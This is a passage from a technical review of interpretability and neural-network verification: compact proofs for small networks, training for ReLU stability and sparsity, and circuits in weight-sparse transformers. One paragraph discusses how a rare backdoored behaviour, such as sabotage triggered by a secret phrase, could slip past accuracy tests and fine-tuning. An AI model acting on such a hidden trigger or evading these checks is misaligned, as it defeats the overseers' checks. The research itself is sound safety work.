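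The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. The guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4 percent over all 100 networks, but it was close to 100 percent for about half of them and 0 for most of the others. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues inspected the weights, they found that the explanation did not hold for 45 of the networks. The guaranteed accuracy for the other 55 averaged 91.7 percent.

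The 45 misfits also have essentially perfect accuracy. But in some of them a vector that should be the same for all the relevant neurons varies, and in others some of the required combinations of vectors are missing. What the explanation leaves over in these networks is part of how they get their answers, so fine-tuning them to fit the explanation would have to teach them a different mechanism rather than just remove noise. That might improve the networks with the varying vector, which tend to have a higher loss and larger weights, as if training had settled on a poor solution.

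An earlier explanation of the same kind of network held that each neuron responds alike to all the rearrangements in a family, known as a coset. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues turned this explanation into a proof as well, but it guaranteed 0 percent accuracy for every network, because the distance between the idealized and trained networks was much larger than the idealized network's lead. The explanation had nevertheless passed a series of tests in which researchers altered parts of a network and measured its accuracy. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated those tests on networks that add numbers modulo 53, the results again supported the coset explanation, which cannot be true there because 53 is prime and the required families don't exist. Passing such tests is thus weak evidence that an explanation is complete enough to fine-tune against.

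### Modular addition and uneven rectangles

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied small transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Their idealized network has infinitely many neurons. Each neuron responds to the inputs *a* and *b* as a wave with its own phase φ, and the score for a candidate answer *c* is an integral over all phases:

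$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct answer. A real network has 512 neurons, split among four frequencies *k* in the main example, so it approximates the integral by adding up a limited number of rectangles under the curve.

Running the network on every input shows that the rectangles miss the integral by 3 to 5 percent, depending on the frequency. A proof whose length grows linearly with the number of neurons guarantees only that they miss it by at most 48 to 70 percent. These percentages are errors in the neurons' combined output relative to the size of the integral, not bounds on accuracy. Yip and colleagues count anything below 100 percent as non-vacuous. The guaranteed error is 11 to 16 times the real one, mainly because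 the proof ignores that overestimates in one region partly cancel underestimates next to it. They know of no way to account for this without much more computation. Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 showed the pattern of matching input and output frequencies in every neuron.

Much of the remainder here is irregular spacing between phases, not small weights that one could push to zero. At one frequency, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 with a standard deviation of 0.049, and the wide gaps greatly increase the proof's error bound. If fine-tuning spaced the phases evenly, gave the rectangles equal widths, and made each neuron's output phase exactly double its input phase, as the idealized version requires, the same formula would lower the guaranteed error at that frequency from 70 percent to about 20. Nobody has reported trying this, but the calculation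 suggests that the penalty should target whatever makes the proof loose, which may not be the size of the leftover weights.

### Rare behaviour inside the supposed noise

The modular addition networks also show that deleting what an explanation leaves over can remove something useful. For most neurons, a single frequency accounts for more than 96 percent of the variation in the input. Yip and colleagues found that the largest part of the rest is usually a wave at twice that frequency. The main mechanism gives the right answer a lead proportional to |cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which is close to zero for some pairs of inputs, and the doubled frequency adds to the lead on just those pairs. Keeping only the main frequency would remove this correction. They don't report how many answers that would change, and since each network uses several frequencies, the others might compensate.

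This repair was easy to find because it affects many inputs. A behaviour that appears on one input in a million is a harder case. It could be harmful, such as sabotage in response to a secret phrase, or useful, such as the correct response to an unusual emergency. Deleting the weights responsible would change average accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points, too little for an ordinary accuracy test to detect. A penalty would probably erase the behaviour too, since the triggering input would almost never appear in the fine-tuning data and the loss would not preserve those weights. Even the reassuring result for the Max-of-4 networks, a gain of 0.01 percentage points, is a net figure. It amounts to about 1,700 of 16.8 million sequences and doesn't show how many right answers became wrong.

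Fine-tuning may also shrink the weights behind a harmful behaviour without disabling it. A proof can help by bounding the effect of everything in the remainder, including anything nobody suspects is there. In the margin example, the ceiling of 8.3 is below the lead of 10, so the remainder can't change the answer on that input. But an average bound of 95 percent still allows one bad input in a million. Gross compared the difficulty to explaining how a person grows, which requires describing the growth processes and also showing that nothing in the body acts like a lethal poison. He thinks interpretability research spends little time on this second kind of question.

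### Which network the proof is about

A guarantee for the fine-tuned network tends not to carry over to the original, even with a bound on the difference between them. In the margin example, the fine-tuned network has a guaranteed lead of 1.7. Fine-tuning removed two thirds of a remainder whose ceiling was 25, so the original's lead could differ by up to 16.7. The guaranteed lead for the original is therefore 1.7 − 16.7 = −15, the same as before fine-tuning. Improving on this would require new information about the part that fine-tuning removed.

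*BlockCert* (2025) keeps the trained transformer as the reference and extracts simplified versions of its blocks one at a time. It attaches a checkable certificate to each and combines these into a certificate for the full model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports that attempts to find a verifiable circuit in a trained model failed, and that the researchers then built one they could verify. An automatic solver can check, for instance, whether this circuit makes the same decision as a reference program on every input in a stated domain. The paper limits its claims to circuits of this kind and does not aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end.

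The remaining choice is to deploy the changed network and accept whatever it has lost. This is easy for a network that picks the largest of four numbers, because the explanation covers everything the network is for and anyone can check the cleaned version by brute force. A language model has many uses that nobody has listed, and its developers could not tell from a proof about some of them whether the cleaning had damaged the others. They would also first need an explanation of the central behaviour. Researchers have so far written such proofs by hand, which *Interactions between crosscoder features* identifies as the main bottleneck for larger models.

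## Sparse weights and stable neurons in formal verifiers

A verifier can automatically search for a proof of local robustness in any ReLU network, so researchers can train the same architecture in two ways and time the verifier on each version. They have run such experiments since 2018, and the results are the most direct measurements of how much training can ease verification.

### How an exact verifier works

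Given enough time, an exact verifier either proves that a network is locally robust at an image or finds a change of at most ε per pixel that alters the network's answer. Without ReLUs, the verifier would only have to solve some linear programs, that is, find the smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints, which standard software does quickly. ReLUs make the problem harder because each one can be on or off.

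The verifier starts by calculating, for every ReLU, a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* on its input over all allowed changes to the image. If *l* is at least 0, the neuron is always on and copies its input. If *u* is at most 0, the neuron is always off and the verifier can drop it. Either way the neuron is stable, and the verifier can treat it as linear. If *l* is negative and *u* is positive, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier may have to split the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off.

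Each half may need to be split again on another unstable neuron, so the number of cases can double with each unstable neuron. Ten unstable neurons give up to 1,024 cases, and a hundred give up to about 10^30. Stable neurons add no cases. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable.

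Verifiers avoid most of the cases by a method called branch and bound. Before each split, the verifier makes a quick, cautious estimate of the smallest lead that the right answer could have in the current case. If this estimate is positive, the case needs no more splits. To make the estimate, the verifier lets the output of each unstable ReLU lie anywhere between certain straight lines, and the space between the lines grows with the distance between *l* and *u*. Unstable neurons therefore add possible splits and also make the estimates looser, so fewer cases end early. The order of the splits matters too, and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) is one of several attempts to choose it better.

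The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with a method that uses graphics processors to calculate the limits quickly. According to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), it won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

### Why sparse weights tighten the limits

The simplest way to find *l* and *u* is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the range of each number. If every input to a neuron can change by at most ε, the weighted sum *z* can change by at most

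$$|\Delta z| \le \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Suppose a neuron has 1,024 inputs and all its weights have the same size *a*. The sum on the right is then 1,024*a*. If training leaves only 4 nonzero weights of that size, the sum is 4*a*, which is 256 times smaller. This comparison overstates the benefit of sparsity, because the sparse neuron also responds less to everything else. A fairer comparison keeps the total of the squared weights the same. The four remaining weights must then each be 16 times larger, since 4 × 16² = 1,024, and the sum is 4 × 16*a* = 64*a*, which is still 16 times smaller than for the dense neuron.

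For example, suppose the dense neuron has 1,024 weights of 1/32, the sparse one has 4 weights of 1/2, and ε is 0.1. The dense neuron's input can change by up to 3.2, and the sparse neuron's by up to 0.2. If both inputs are 1 on the original image, the dense neuron's input can range from −2.2 to 4.2, so the neuron is unstable. The sparse neuron's input can range only from 0.8 to 1.2, so that neuron is stable. Random changes of 0.1 up or down would typically shift either input by only about 0.1, so a test with random noise would not reveal the difference.

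In the first layer, an attacker can actually reach the figure of 3.2 by choosing the direction of change for each pixel separately. Sparsity in this layer therefore makes a neuron harder to disturb as well as easier to verify. Xiao and colleagues point out that for a purely linear network, training against worst-case changes amounts to penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values (the L1 norm), a standard way to make weights sparse.

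In later layers, the inputs to a neuron depend on one another, and interval arithmetic ignores this. In a small example from Xiao and colleagues, one neuron computes 2 + *x* and another 2 − *x*, where *x* is between 0 and 1, and the next neuron adds the two results. The first result is between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts the total between 3 and 5, although it is always 4. Since both neurons are always on, a better method can substitute their formulas and cancel *x*. It could not do this if one of them were unstable. Stable neurons therefore also help tighten the bounds on later layers.

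If both neurons had computed 2 + *x*, interval arithmetic would have given the exact range, 4 to 6. *T4V* (Lin, Ivanov and colleagues, 2022) applies this fact in a training method that penalizes negative weights, so that most weights in a layer have the same sign. On images of digits and small photographs, the method made verification considerably easier with a small loss of accuracy and robustness, but past a certain point the loss became too large to accept.

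However, sparsity does not guarantee stability. If the sparse neuron's input were 0.1 on the original image instead of 1, its range would be −0.1 to 0.3, and the verifier might still have to split on it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *Linearity Grafting* that sparse weights need not produce stable neurons, especially in convolutional networks, where each neuron depends on only a small patch of the image.

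### The first networks trained for verifiability

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake had already observed that sparse weights made networks easier to verify, and had proposed a training penalty to increase the number of stable ReLUs. Xiao and colleagues put both ideas into practice, using that paper's exact verifier.

They worked with MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their standard network has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters and a layer of 100 neurons, which comes to about 4,800 ReLUs on MNIST. All versions of the network went through adversarial training, in which the training images include changes chosen to cause mistakes. Xiao and colleagues then added four measures one after another:

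- An L1 penalty on the weights, as strong as possible without hurting accuracy.
- Pruning of small weights, which sets every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero.
- Pruning of ReLUs that are nearly always on or nearly always off. If a ReLU is on for less than 10 percent of the training images, its output becomes zero, and if it is off for less than 10 percent, it becomes a plain copy of its input.
- A stability penalty, which they call RS Loss, on ReLUs whose limits lie on opposite sides of zero.

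The stability penalty for a ReLU with limits *l* and *u* is

$$F(u, l) = -\tanh(1 + u\,l)$$

and training adds up these terms over all ReLUs. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If *l* is 1 and *u* is 2, their product is positive and the penalty is close to −1, its lowest value. If *l* is −1 and *u* is 2, the penalty is 0.76. Training can lower it by moving both limits to the same side of zero or by bringing them closer together. A simple count of unstable neurons would not work, because it changes in jumps and gives training no direction in which to adjust the weights.

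The bounds come from a version of interval arithmetic that uses cancellation between neurons that are always active. They are sometimes too wide, so the penalty also applies to some stable neurons, but it applies to every unstable one.

These are the results on MNIST for changes of up to 0.1 in pixel value, where 0 is black and 1 is white. "Proved robust" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved, within the time limit, that no allowed change alters the classification.

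| Training | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Unstable ReLUs | Average solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| + L1 penalty | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 s |
| + pruning of small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 s |
| + pruning of ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| + stability penalty | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |

The L1 penalty made the largest difference and lowered accuracy by 0.17 percentage points. The first row is not strictly comparable with the others, because the verifier had an hour per image instead of two minutes, and Xiao and colleagues checked only 100 images instead of 10,000. With the L1 penalty, about 14 percent of images still reached the two-minute limit, so the average of 22 seconds would be higher without the limit. But the verifier proved far more in two minutes than it previously had in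 an hour.

Sparsity helped partly by stabilizing neurons, since the L1 penalty also cut the number of unstable ReLUs by two thirds. Pruning small weights hardly changed that number but still nearly halved the solve time, probably because the linear programs had fewer variables. The time the verifier needs to set up the problem for each image also fell, from 651 seconds with adversarial training alone to 79 with the L1 penalty and 19 with pruning.

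A strong attack failed to change the answer on 95.0 percent of images for the network in the first row and 95.1 percent for the network in the last row, so the two were about equally robust against this attack. But the verifier could prove robustness on a larger share of images for the network in the last row.

The stability penalty made verification 13 times faster in this setting. A heavier penalty made it 65 times faster, but accuracy was then a full percentage point lower. The other four settings show how the standard penalty fared with larger changes and harder images:

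| Images and size of change | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Average solve time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40 → 98.10% | 86.45 → 89.79% | 9.4 → 1.1 s | 8 times |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75 → 97.33% | 77.99 → 80.68% | 11.8 → 2.8 s | 4 times |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64 → 61.12% | 45.53 → 45.93% | 21.8 → 13.5 s | 1.6 times |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69 → 40.45% | 7.09 → 20.27% | 82.9 → 22.3 s | 3.7 times |

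The penalty barely lowers accuracy on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it lowers accuracy by 3.5 points for the smaller input changes and 10 points for the larger ones. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs. Certified training, which builds a verifier's worst-case estimate into the loss, did better on CIFAR-10. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, a method by Mirman and colleagues reached 54.2 percent accuracy and proved 35.2 percent of images robust to changes slightly smaller than 8/255.

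Larger networks also remained hard to verify, even with the stability penalty. One with four convolutional layers resisted attack on 93.3 percent of MNIST images with changes of up to 0.3, but the verifier could prove it robust on only 59.6 percent.

In each setting, Xiao and colleagues compared one network trained with the penalty and one trained without. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports that the share of images proved robust can vary greatly between networks that differ only in their random start. The gain of 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 could therefore easily be due to chance, but a rise from 19 to 82 percent probably isn't.

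### Later methods and their costs

Some researchers make a network sparse after training. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) found that pruning allowed existing verifiers to analyse networks they could not otherwise check. Ordinary pruning removes small weights without accounting for the effect on robustness. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, instead choose new weights one layer at a time. They minimize the sum of the absolute weights while keeping the layer's outputs close to the old ones and the network's answers on a validation set unchanged.

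On MNIST, the verifier could prove robustness for up to 76 times as many images as before, in as little as a third of the time, with comparable accuracy. For networks that detect epileptic seizures from brain recordings and irregular heartbeats from heart recordings, the gains were up to 24-fold and 34-fold. Gains this large are possible only when the verifier could prove very little about the original network. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also notes that the optimization takes a lot of computation and may not scale to large networks.

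A proof about a modified network does not verify the original, so the method in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) leaves the network unchanged and looks for neurons that become stable during the proof, after earlier splits have narrowed the range of inputs. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) gives a condition under which a guarantee for a pruned network carries over to the original. If no output score differs between the two networks by more than τ anywhere in the neighbourhood, the correct answer's lead is at most 2τ smaller in the original. This still requires proving the value of τ, but only for a small neighbourhood rather than for all inputs.

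Another option is to replace ReLUs with parametric ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a slope learned in training instead of setting them to zero, and so can be closer to a straight line. *Verification-friendly Networks* (2022) reports that parametric ReLUs cut the computation needed for verification about tenfold and the number of timeouts by 30 to 100 percent, without loss of accuracy.

Chen and colleagues went further and replaced groups of ReLUs with linear functions. They picked neurons that were often unstable but seemed to have little effect on the network's output, then trained the slope and intercept of each function along with the weights. With half of the neurons replaced, the share of MNIST images verified as robust rose from 0.1 to 82.3 percent, while accuracy fell only from 99.3 to 98.7 percent. The average verification time fell from 262 to 40 seconds.

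For the same architecture on CIFAR-10, the share of images proved robust rose from 1.3 to 39.1 percent, but accuracy fell by 22.7 points. The verifier ran out of memory on the original version of a network with 17.2 million parameters. After the change, it proved 28.3 percent of images robust, but the network's accuracy fell from 90.7 to 62.6 percent. Linear functions are easy to verify, but a network needs some nonlinearity to tell photographs apart.

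Liu and colleagues returned to penalizing instability, but without calculating limits during training. For each training image, their method searches for a slightly altered version that makes the neurons behave as differently as possible, then penalizes the difference. They argue that a penalty based on limits is tied to the size of alteration used in training, so its benefit can disappear at other sizes.

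In a test on an MNIST network with 1.9 million parameters and changes of up to 0.2, the verifier proved 46.3 percent of images robust, compared with 1.5 percent with the penalty from Xiao and colleagues and at most 2.3 percent with two standard kinds of adversarial training. Accuracy was 99.0 percent, compared with 99.1 to 99.3 percent for the others. With changes of up to 0.3, the verifier proved no images robust for any of these versions. The largest reported speed-up is 450 percent. On a smaller network, for example, the average time was 8.7 seconds, compared with 39.1 seconds for the older penalty.

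Adding the new penalty to the older one raised the share proved for the larger network by 87 points and lowered its accuracy by half a point. The same combination lowered the smallest network's accuracy by 3.5 points.

Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison in *Training for Verification*. They combined three ways of making neurons stable with six ways of estimating which ones are unstable, and tested the combinations on three verifiers and three networks, each trained from five random starts. Verifiers had solved 89 percent of the problems in the 2022 competition within 30 seconds, so Xu and colleagues designed harder ones, choosing the size of the input changes so that robust and non-robust cases were about equally common.

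With the best combinations, verifiers solved up to 5.9 times as many problems and ran up to 14 times faster, with no loss of accuracy. Combinations that lost about one point of accuracy made them more than 30 times faster. These are the best results from a large table, and no combination was best in every case. In the one convolutional network, most neurons were already stable, and the gains were modest. One way of estimating stability made training take more than five times as long.

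*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) extends the idea beyond small neighbourhoods. It studies small networks that stand in for a complicated formula inside an optimization problem. The solver has to find the best input anywhere in the allowed range, so the limits on each neuron must hold over that whole range. Tsay penalizes the distance between these limits, the number of unstable neurons, or the gap between the solver's quick estimate and the network's true output. Compared with unpenalized training, this cut solve times by up to four orders of magnitude while accuracy remained competitive. One of the examples is a network with two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons. Covering the whole input range would be far harder for MNIST images, which have 784 dimensions.

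### Small neighbourhoods and unreadable proofs

When 94.33 percent of MNIST test images are proved robust, the verifier has found a separate proof for each of 9,433 images, and each proof covers only that image and its immediate surroundings. The percentage is an average over a sample, whereas the bounds of Gross and colleagues hold for the average over all 16.8 million possible inputs. Xiao and colleagues expect their methods to help verify other properties too, since sparse weights and stable neurons simplify any calculation of this kind, but they tested only robustness. None of the experiments described here involved a language model.

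Stability around each image also does not make a network simple as a whole. If every neuron is stable in a neighbourhood, the network is linear there, but different neurons may be on around the next image, so the network may follow a different linear rule for each of 10,000 images. A penalty on instability does not encourage these rules to have anything in common. Stability over the whole input range, as in Tsay's networks, is a much stronger property, because a neuron that is always on or always off over that range is linear, and one can rewrite the network without it.

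The proofs are also hard to learn from. A finished proof is a list of cases, possibly thousands, each with a set of neurons that are on or off and a number confirming that the correct answer still scores highest. It shows that no allowed change to a particular image of a 7 makes the network read it as a 1, but it does not explain how the network recognizes a 7. Xiao and colleagues thought many of their methods compress networks into simpler forms, but they measured this only by speed and accuracy and did not examine whether people could understand the compressed networks any better.

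## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI examined whether sparse weights make language models easier for people to understand. They trained transformers in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, then traced, connection by connection, how these models carry out simple tasks.

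They expected sparsity to work against superposition. In a dense model, every neuron connects to every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one of the numbers in the running sum), so a concept can spread over hundreds of channels without needing extra connections. If a neuron can keep only a few connections, each channel a concept occupies uses up a connection that could have served another purpose. Training should then favour solutions that store a concept in one or two channels and compute it with one or two neurons.

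### A shrinking budget of weights

The models follow the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Most have eight layers, 2,048 channels and a context of 256 tokens. They learned to predict Python code written by larger OpenAI models. About 10 billion tokens of this code were deliberately simple and repetitive, and 25 billion more were closer to ordinary code.

Each training step has two parts. First AdamW, a standard optimizer, moves every weight a little, using running averages of that weight's past gradients. Then the program keeps the *k* largest entries of each matrix, by absolute value, and sets all the others to exactly zero:

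$$W_{t+1} = \mathrm{Top}_k\,(W_t + \Delta W_t)$$

Suppose a matrix has the four entries 0.50, −0.30, 0 and 0, and *k* is 2. If the AdamW step (exaggerated here) changes them to 0.48, −0.11, 0.13 and 0.02, the first and third are kept and the other two are set to zero. A deleted connection can come back because Gao and colleagues still compute gradients for the weights at zero. But it starts from zero at every step, so it returns only if a single step makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest weight that would otherwise be kept.

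Every matrix, including the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors, keeps the same fraction of its entries. The total number of nonzero weights, L0, falls linearly over the first half of training, or the first 80 percent for the largest and sparsest models. If it falls over the first half, a model with 100 million weights and a target of 100,000 still has about 50 million after a quarter of its training. The learning rate, or step size, rises in proportion to 1/√L0, so a hundredfold cut in L0 makes it ten times larger. Without that adjustment, lowering L0 gradually brought no benefit. Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights, a method from earlier research, and got a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

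One component stays dense: a table with a row for each possible last token and a column for each possible next token. The model adds the last token's row to its final scores. Without the table, the sparse weights would have to encode which tokens commonly follow which. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, while the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues plot have only 0.9 million nonzero weights elsewhere. Despite its size, the table doesn't make the model harder to understand or to prove things about, because its contribution depends only on the last token and can be looked up.

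In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), other researchers apply the same training method to a 416-million-parameter transformer that predicts steps in computer-checked mathematical proofs, but they set at most 90 percent of the weights to zero.

### Zero weights, silent neurons and unused experts

The word "sparse" has several meanings in this field, and they matter differently for verification.

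| | What is zero or unused | Does it depend on the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight sparsity | Individual connections | No |
| Activation sparsity | The outputs of most neurons or channels | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | Large blocks of weights, which are themselves nonzero | Yes |

A proof can ignore a zero weight for all inputs. Whether a neuron is inactive depends on the input, so a proof has to establish when that happens. It also has to establish which blocks a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 uses for a given token. Gao and colleagues call mixture-of-experts models weight-dense.

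Gao and colleagues' models combine weight sparsity with mild activation sparsity. At most points inside each layer, a function keeps the quarter of the values that are largest in absolute size and sets the rest to zero. Some activation sparsity improved the balance between capability and circuit size, but too much made it worse. Weight sparsity can also be used alone, and in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned activation sparsity off when they trained a weight-sparse model for comparison. The two kinds of sparsity are still related. Gao and colleagues found that as they removed more weights, activity in the residual stream became more concentrated in a few channels, although nothing in the training set any of the stream's channels to zero.

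### Isolating a circuit with learned masks

A model with a million nonzero weights is still far too large to read. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. In another, it must choose whether `.add` or `+=` follows a variable's name, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string. In others, it must determine whether a line begins a `for` loop or a `while` loop, or whether the code is inside a list or a dictionary.

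For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that can do it. Each node in a circuit is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one residual channel at the point where a layer reads it or writes to it. The edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

The search gives every node *i* an adjustable number $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1, which acts as a switch on the node's value $x_i$:

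$$x_i \;\to\; \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } \tau_i > 0 \\ \mu_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the node's average value over the training data. A deleted node therefore stays at its usual level but no longer responds to the input. The switches are the same for all prompts and all positions in the text. The model's weights don't change during the search, which adjusts only the switches, so as to minimize

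$$\text{task loss} + c \times (\text{number of nodes kept})$$

A tiny change to $\tau_i$ usually doesn't flip the on-off switch, so the switch gives no gradient for training. The program therefore treats the switch as a smooth curve when it computes gradients and as a true switch when it runs the model. The results depend heavily on settings such as *c*, so Gao and colleagues repeated the search 256 times for each combination of model and task. They found much smaller circuits this way than by keeping the nodes with the largest estimated effect.

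The search ends with the smallest circuit whose task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct continuation a probability of about 86 percent ($e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86$). Guessing between two options gives a loss of 0.69. Adjusting the final scores with one scaling factor and one shift helps the pruned model reach the 0.15 target, though Gao and colleagues say they are unsure whether this is justified in general.

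In a comparison of a sparse and a dense model that predict Python equally well, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges, averaged over the tasks. The ratio was roughly the same at every target task loss, and the circuits could be made as accurate as desired by allowing more edges. When only the circuit was deleted and the rest of the model was left running, performance on the task collapsed.

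The factor of 16 may somewhat overstate the benefit of sparsity, because the search deletes nodes and not individual edges. Gao and colleagues would prefer to prune edges directly. When two connected nodes survive in a dense model, the weight between them counts as an edge even if it does nothing for the task. But a proof about the dense model would still have to deal with these weights.

### How a model closes a string

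Gao and colleagues chose three simple-looking circuits from two models and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. The clearest circuit closes strings. After `print("hello`, for example, the model must choose between `")` and `')`. Its vocabulary treats an opening parenthesis and quote as a single token, so the right choice depends on whether that token was `("` or `('`.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. (A channel counts as one node where a layer writes to it and as another where a layer reads it.) The edges do the following:

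| Connection | Edges | If the string began with `("` | If it began with `('` |
|---|---|---|---|
| From two embedding channels to two neurons in the first layer | 2 | The double-quote neuron responds | The single-quote neuron responds |
| From both neurons to a "quote detector" channel | 2 | Positive | Positive |
| From both neurons to a "quote type" channel | 2 | Positive | Negative |
| From the detector to the key of an attention head | 1 | The head attends to this token | The head attends to this token |
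| From the type channel to the head's value | 1 | The head picks up "double" | The head picks up "single" |
| From the head to an output channel | 1 | Positive, which favours `")` | Negative, which favours `')` |

A token's key determines how much attention it attracts, and its value is what the head copies from it. The head is ten layers later and operates at the position of the last token, `hello`. Its query determines what it looks for and is about the same whatever the last token is, so the head always looks for a quote.

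An example with invented numbers shows why this works at a distance. Suppose the opening quote has an attention score of 6 and every other token has a score of 0. With 10 other tokens, the quote gets $e^6/(e^6 + 10)$, or 98 percent of the attention. With 250 others, it still gets 62 percent. If the other tokens have nothing in the type channel, the head's output is weaker in the longer text but has the same sign, which the model uses to choose between the two closing quotes.

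An earlier string with the other kind of quote would presumably attract attention too, and the nine edges alone don't explain how the model would then prefer the more recent string. Gao and colleagues say they are confident in the mechanism only for the prompts in their task. They also examined some of the nodes on ordinary training text. The output channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, but they picked this example because it is so clean, and other nodes respond to more than one thing.

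The description is also slightly simpler than the model. Gao and colleagues tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value for all training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query. So the constant accounts for about 82 percent of the query's contribution, and the other 18 percent is unexplained.

The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges, of which the circuit uses 9. In a dense model with 2,048 channels, the same four components would have about 16,000. This is why Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found the string mechanism by following connections through the model, without thinking of the task first. The small number of edges also matters for proofs, because the 32 outside the circuit are few enough to examine individually.

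OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the same circuit more briefly. OpenAI also released the weights, and readers can browse one model's neurons on Neuronpedia's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* page.

### Counting brackets, and a prediction that came true

In the second task, the model must close a list with `]`, or with `]]` if the list is nested in another. Gao and colleagues are "reasonably confident" that the model does this in three steps.

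The embedding of the token `[` writes to three residual channels, which feed a single value channel in an attention head. This value channel detects open brackets. The head attends equally to every token, so it averages the detector over the whole context, and it writes the result to a channel that represents nesting depth. Two layers later, a second head turns the depth into a yes-or-no signal. It has an attention sink, a built-in constant that absorbs nearly all the attention unless some token's score exceeds it. The head therefore adds almost nothing when the depth signal is weak, but writes to a channel that favours `]]` when it is strong.

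The weak point is the average. To take made-up numbers again, suppose each open bracket counts as 1, every other token as 0, and the second head responds to averages above 0.15:

| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | Yes |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | Yes |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | No |
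| Short flat list after a stray `[` | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | No |

If the explanation is right, the full model should make both kinds of mistake, not just the pruned circuit. Gao and colleagues tested this. As they lengthened a nested list, up to around 70 elements, the signal in the depth channel faded and the model began to answer `]`. When they put a comment containing an unmatched `[` before a flat list, the model closed the list with `]]`. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists.

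This successful prediction is better evidence for the explanation than the pruning results, because the pruning search looked for any set of nodes that does well on the task, whereas the prediction concerned inputs outside the task and could easily have failed. It also suggests what an exact property would have to include. "The model closes nested lists correctly" is false, so a provable statement would need to limit the length of the list and set a condition on what comes before it. For a string, a weaker signal still gives the right answer if its sign is correct, but for a list the answer depends on the signal's size, so a proof would have to track that size much more closely.

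The drawing of the bracket circuit, which has 7 nodes and 4 edges, is simplified. The circuit's six main channels have 283 edges connecting them to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons in other layers, with another 1,217 edges, because these mostly seemed to amplify existing signals. They scaled up two of the remaining signals by hand to compensate. To check one of these simplifications, they replaced the extra attention layer's output in the relevant channel with a linear function of the earlier layer's output. The loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted that output. The extra layer is therefore largely redundant, but Gao and colleagues warn that careless rescaling could hide superposition. They think this circuit would be difficult to trace without starting from the task.

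### Tracking a variable's type

The third circuit is only partly understood. The code contains the line `current = set()` or `current = ""`, and the name `current` appears again many tokens later. The model must predict `.add` in the first case and `+=` in the second.

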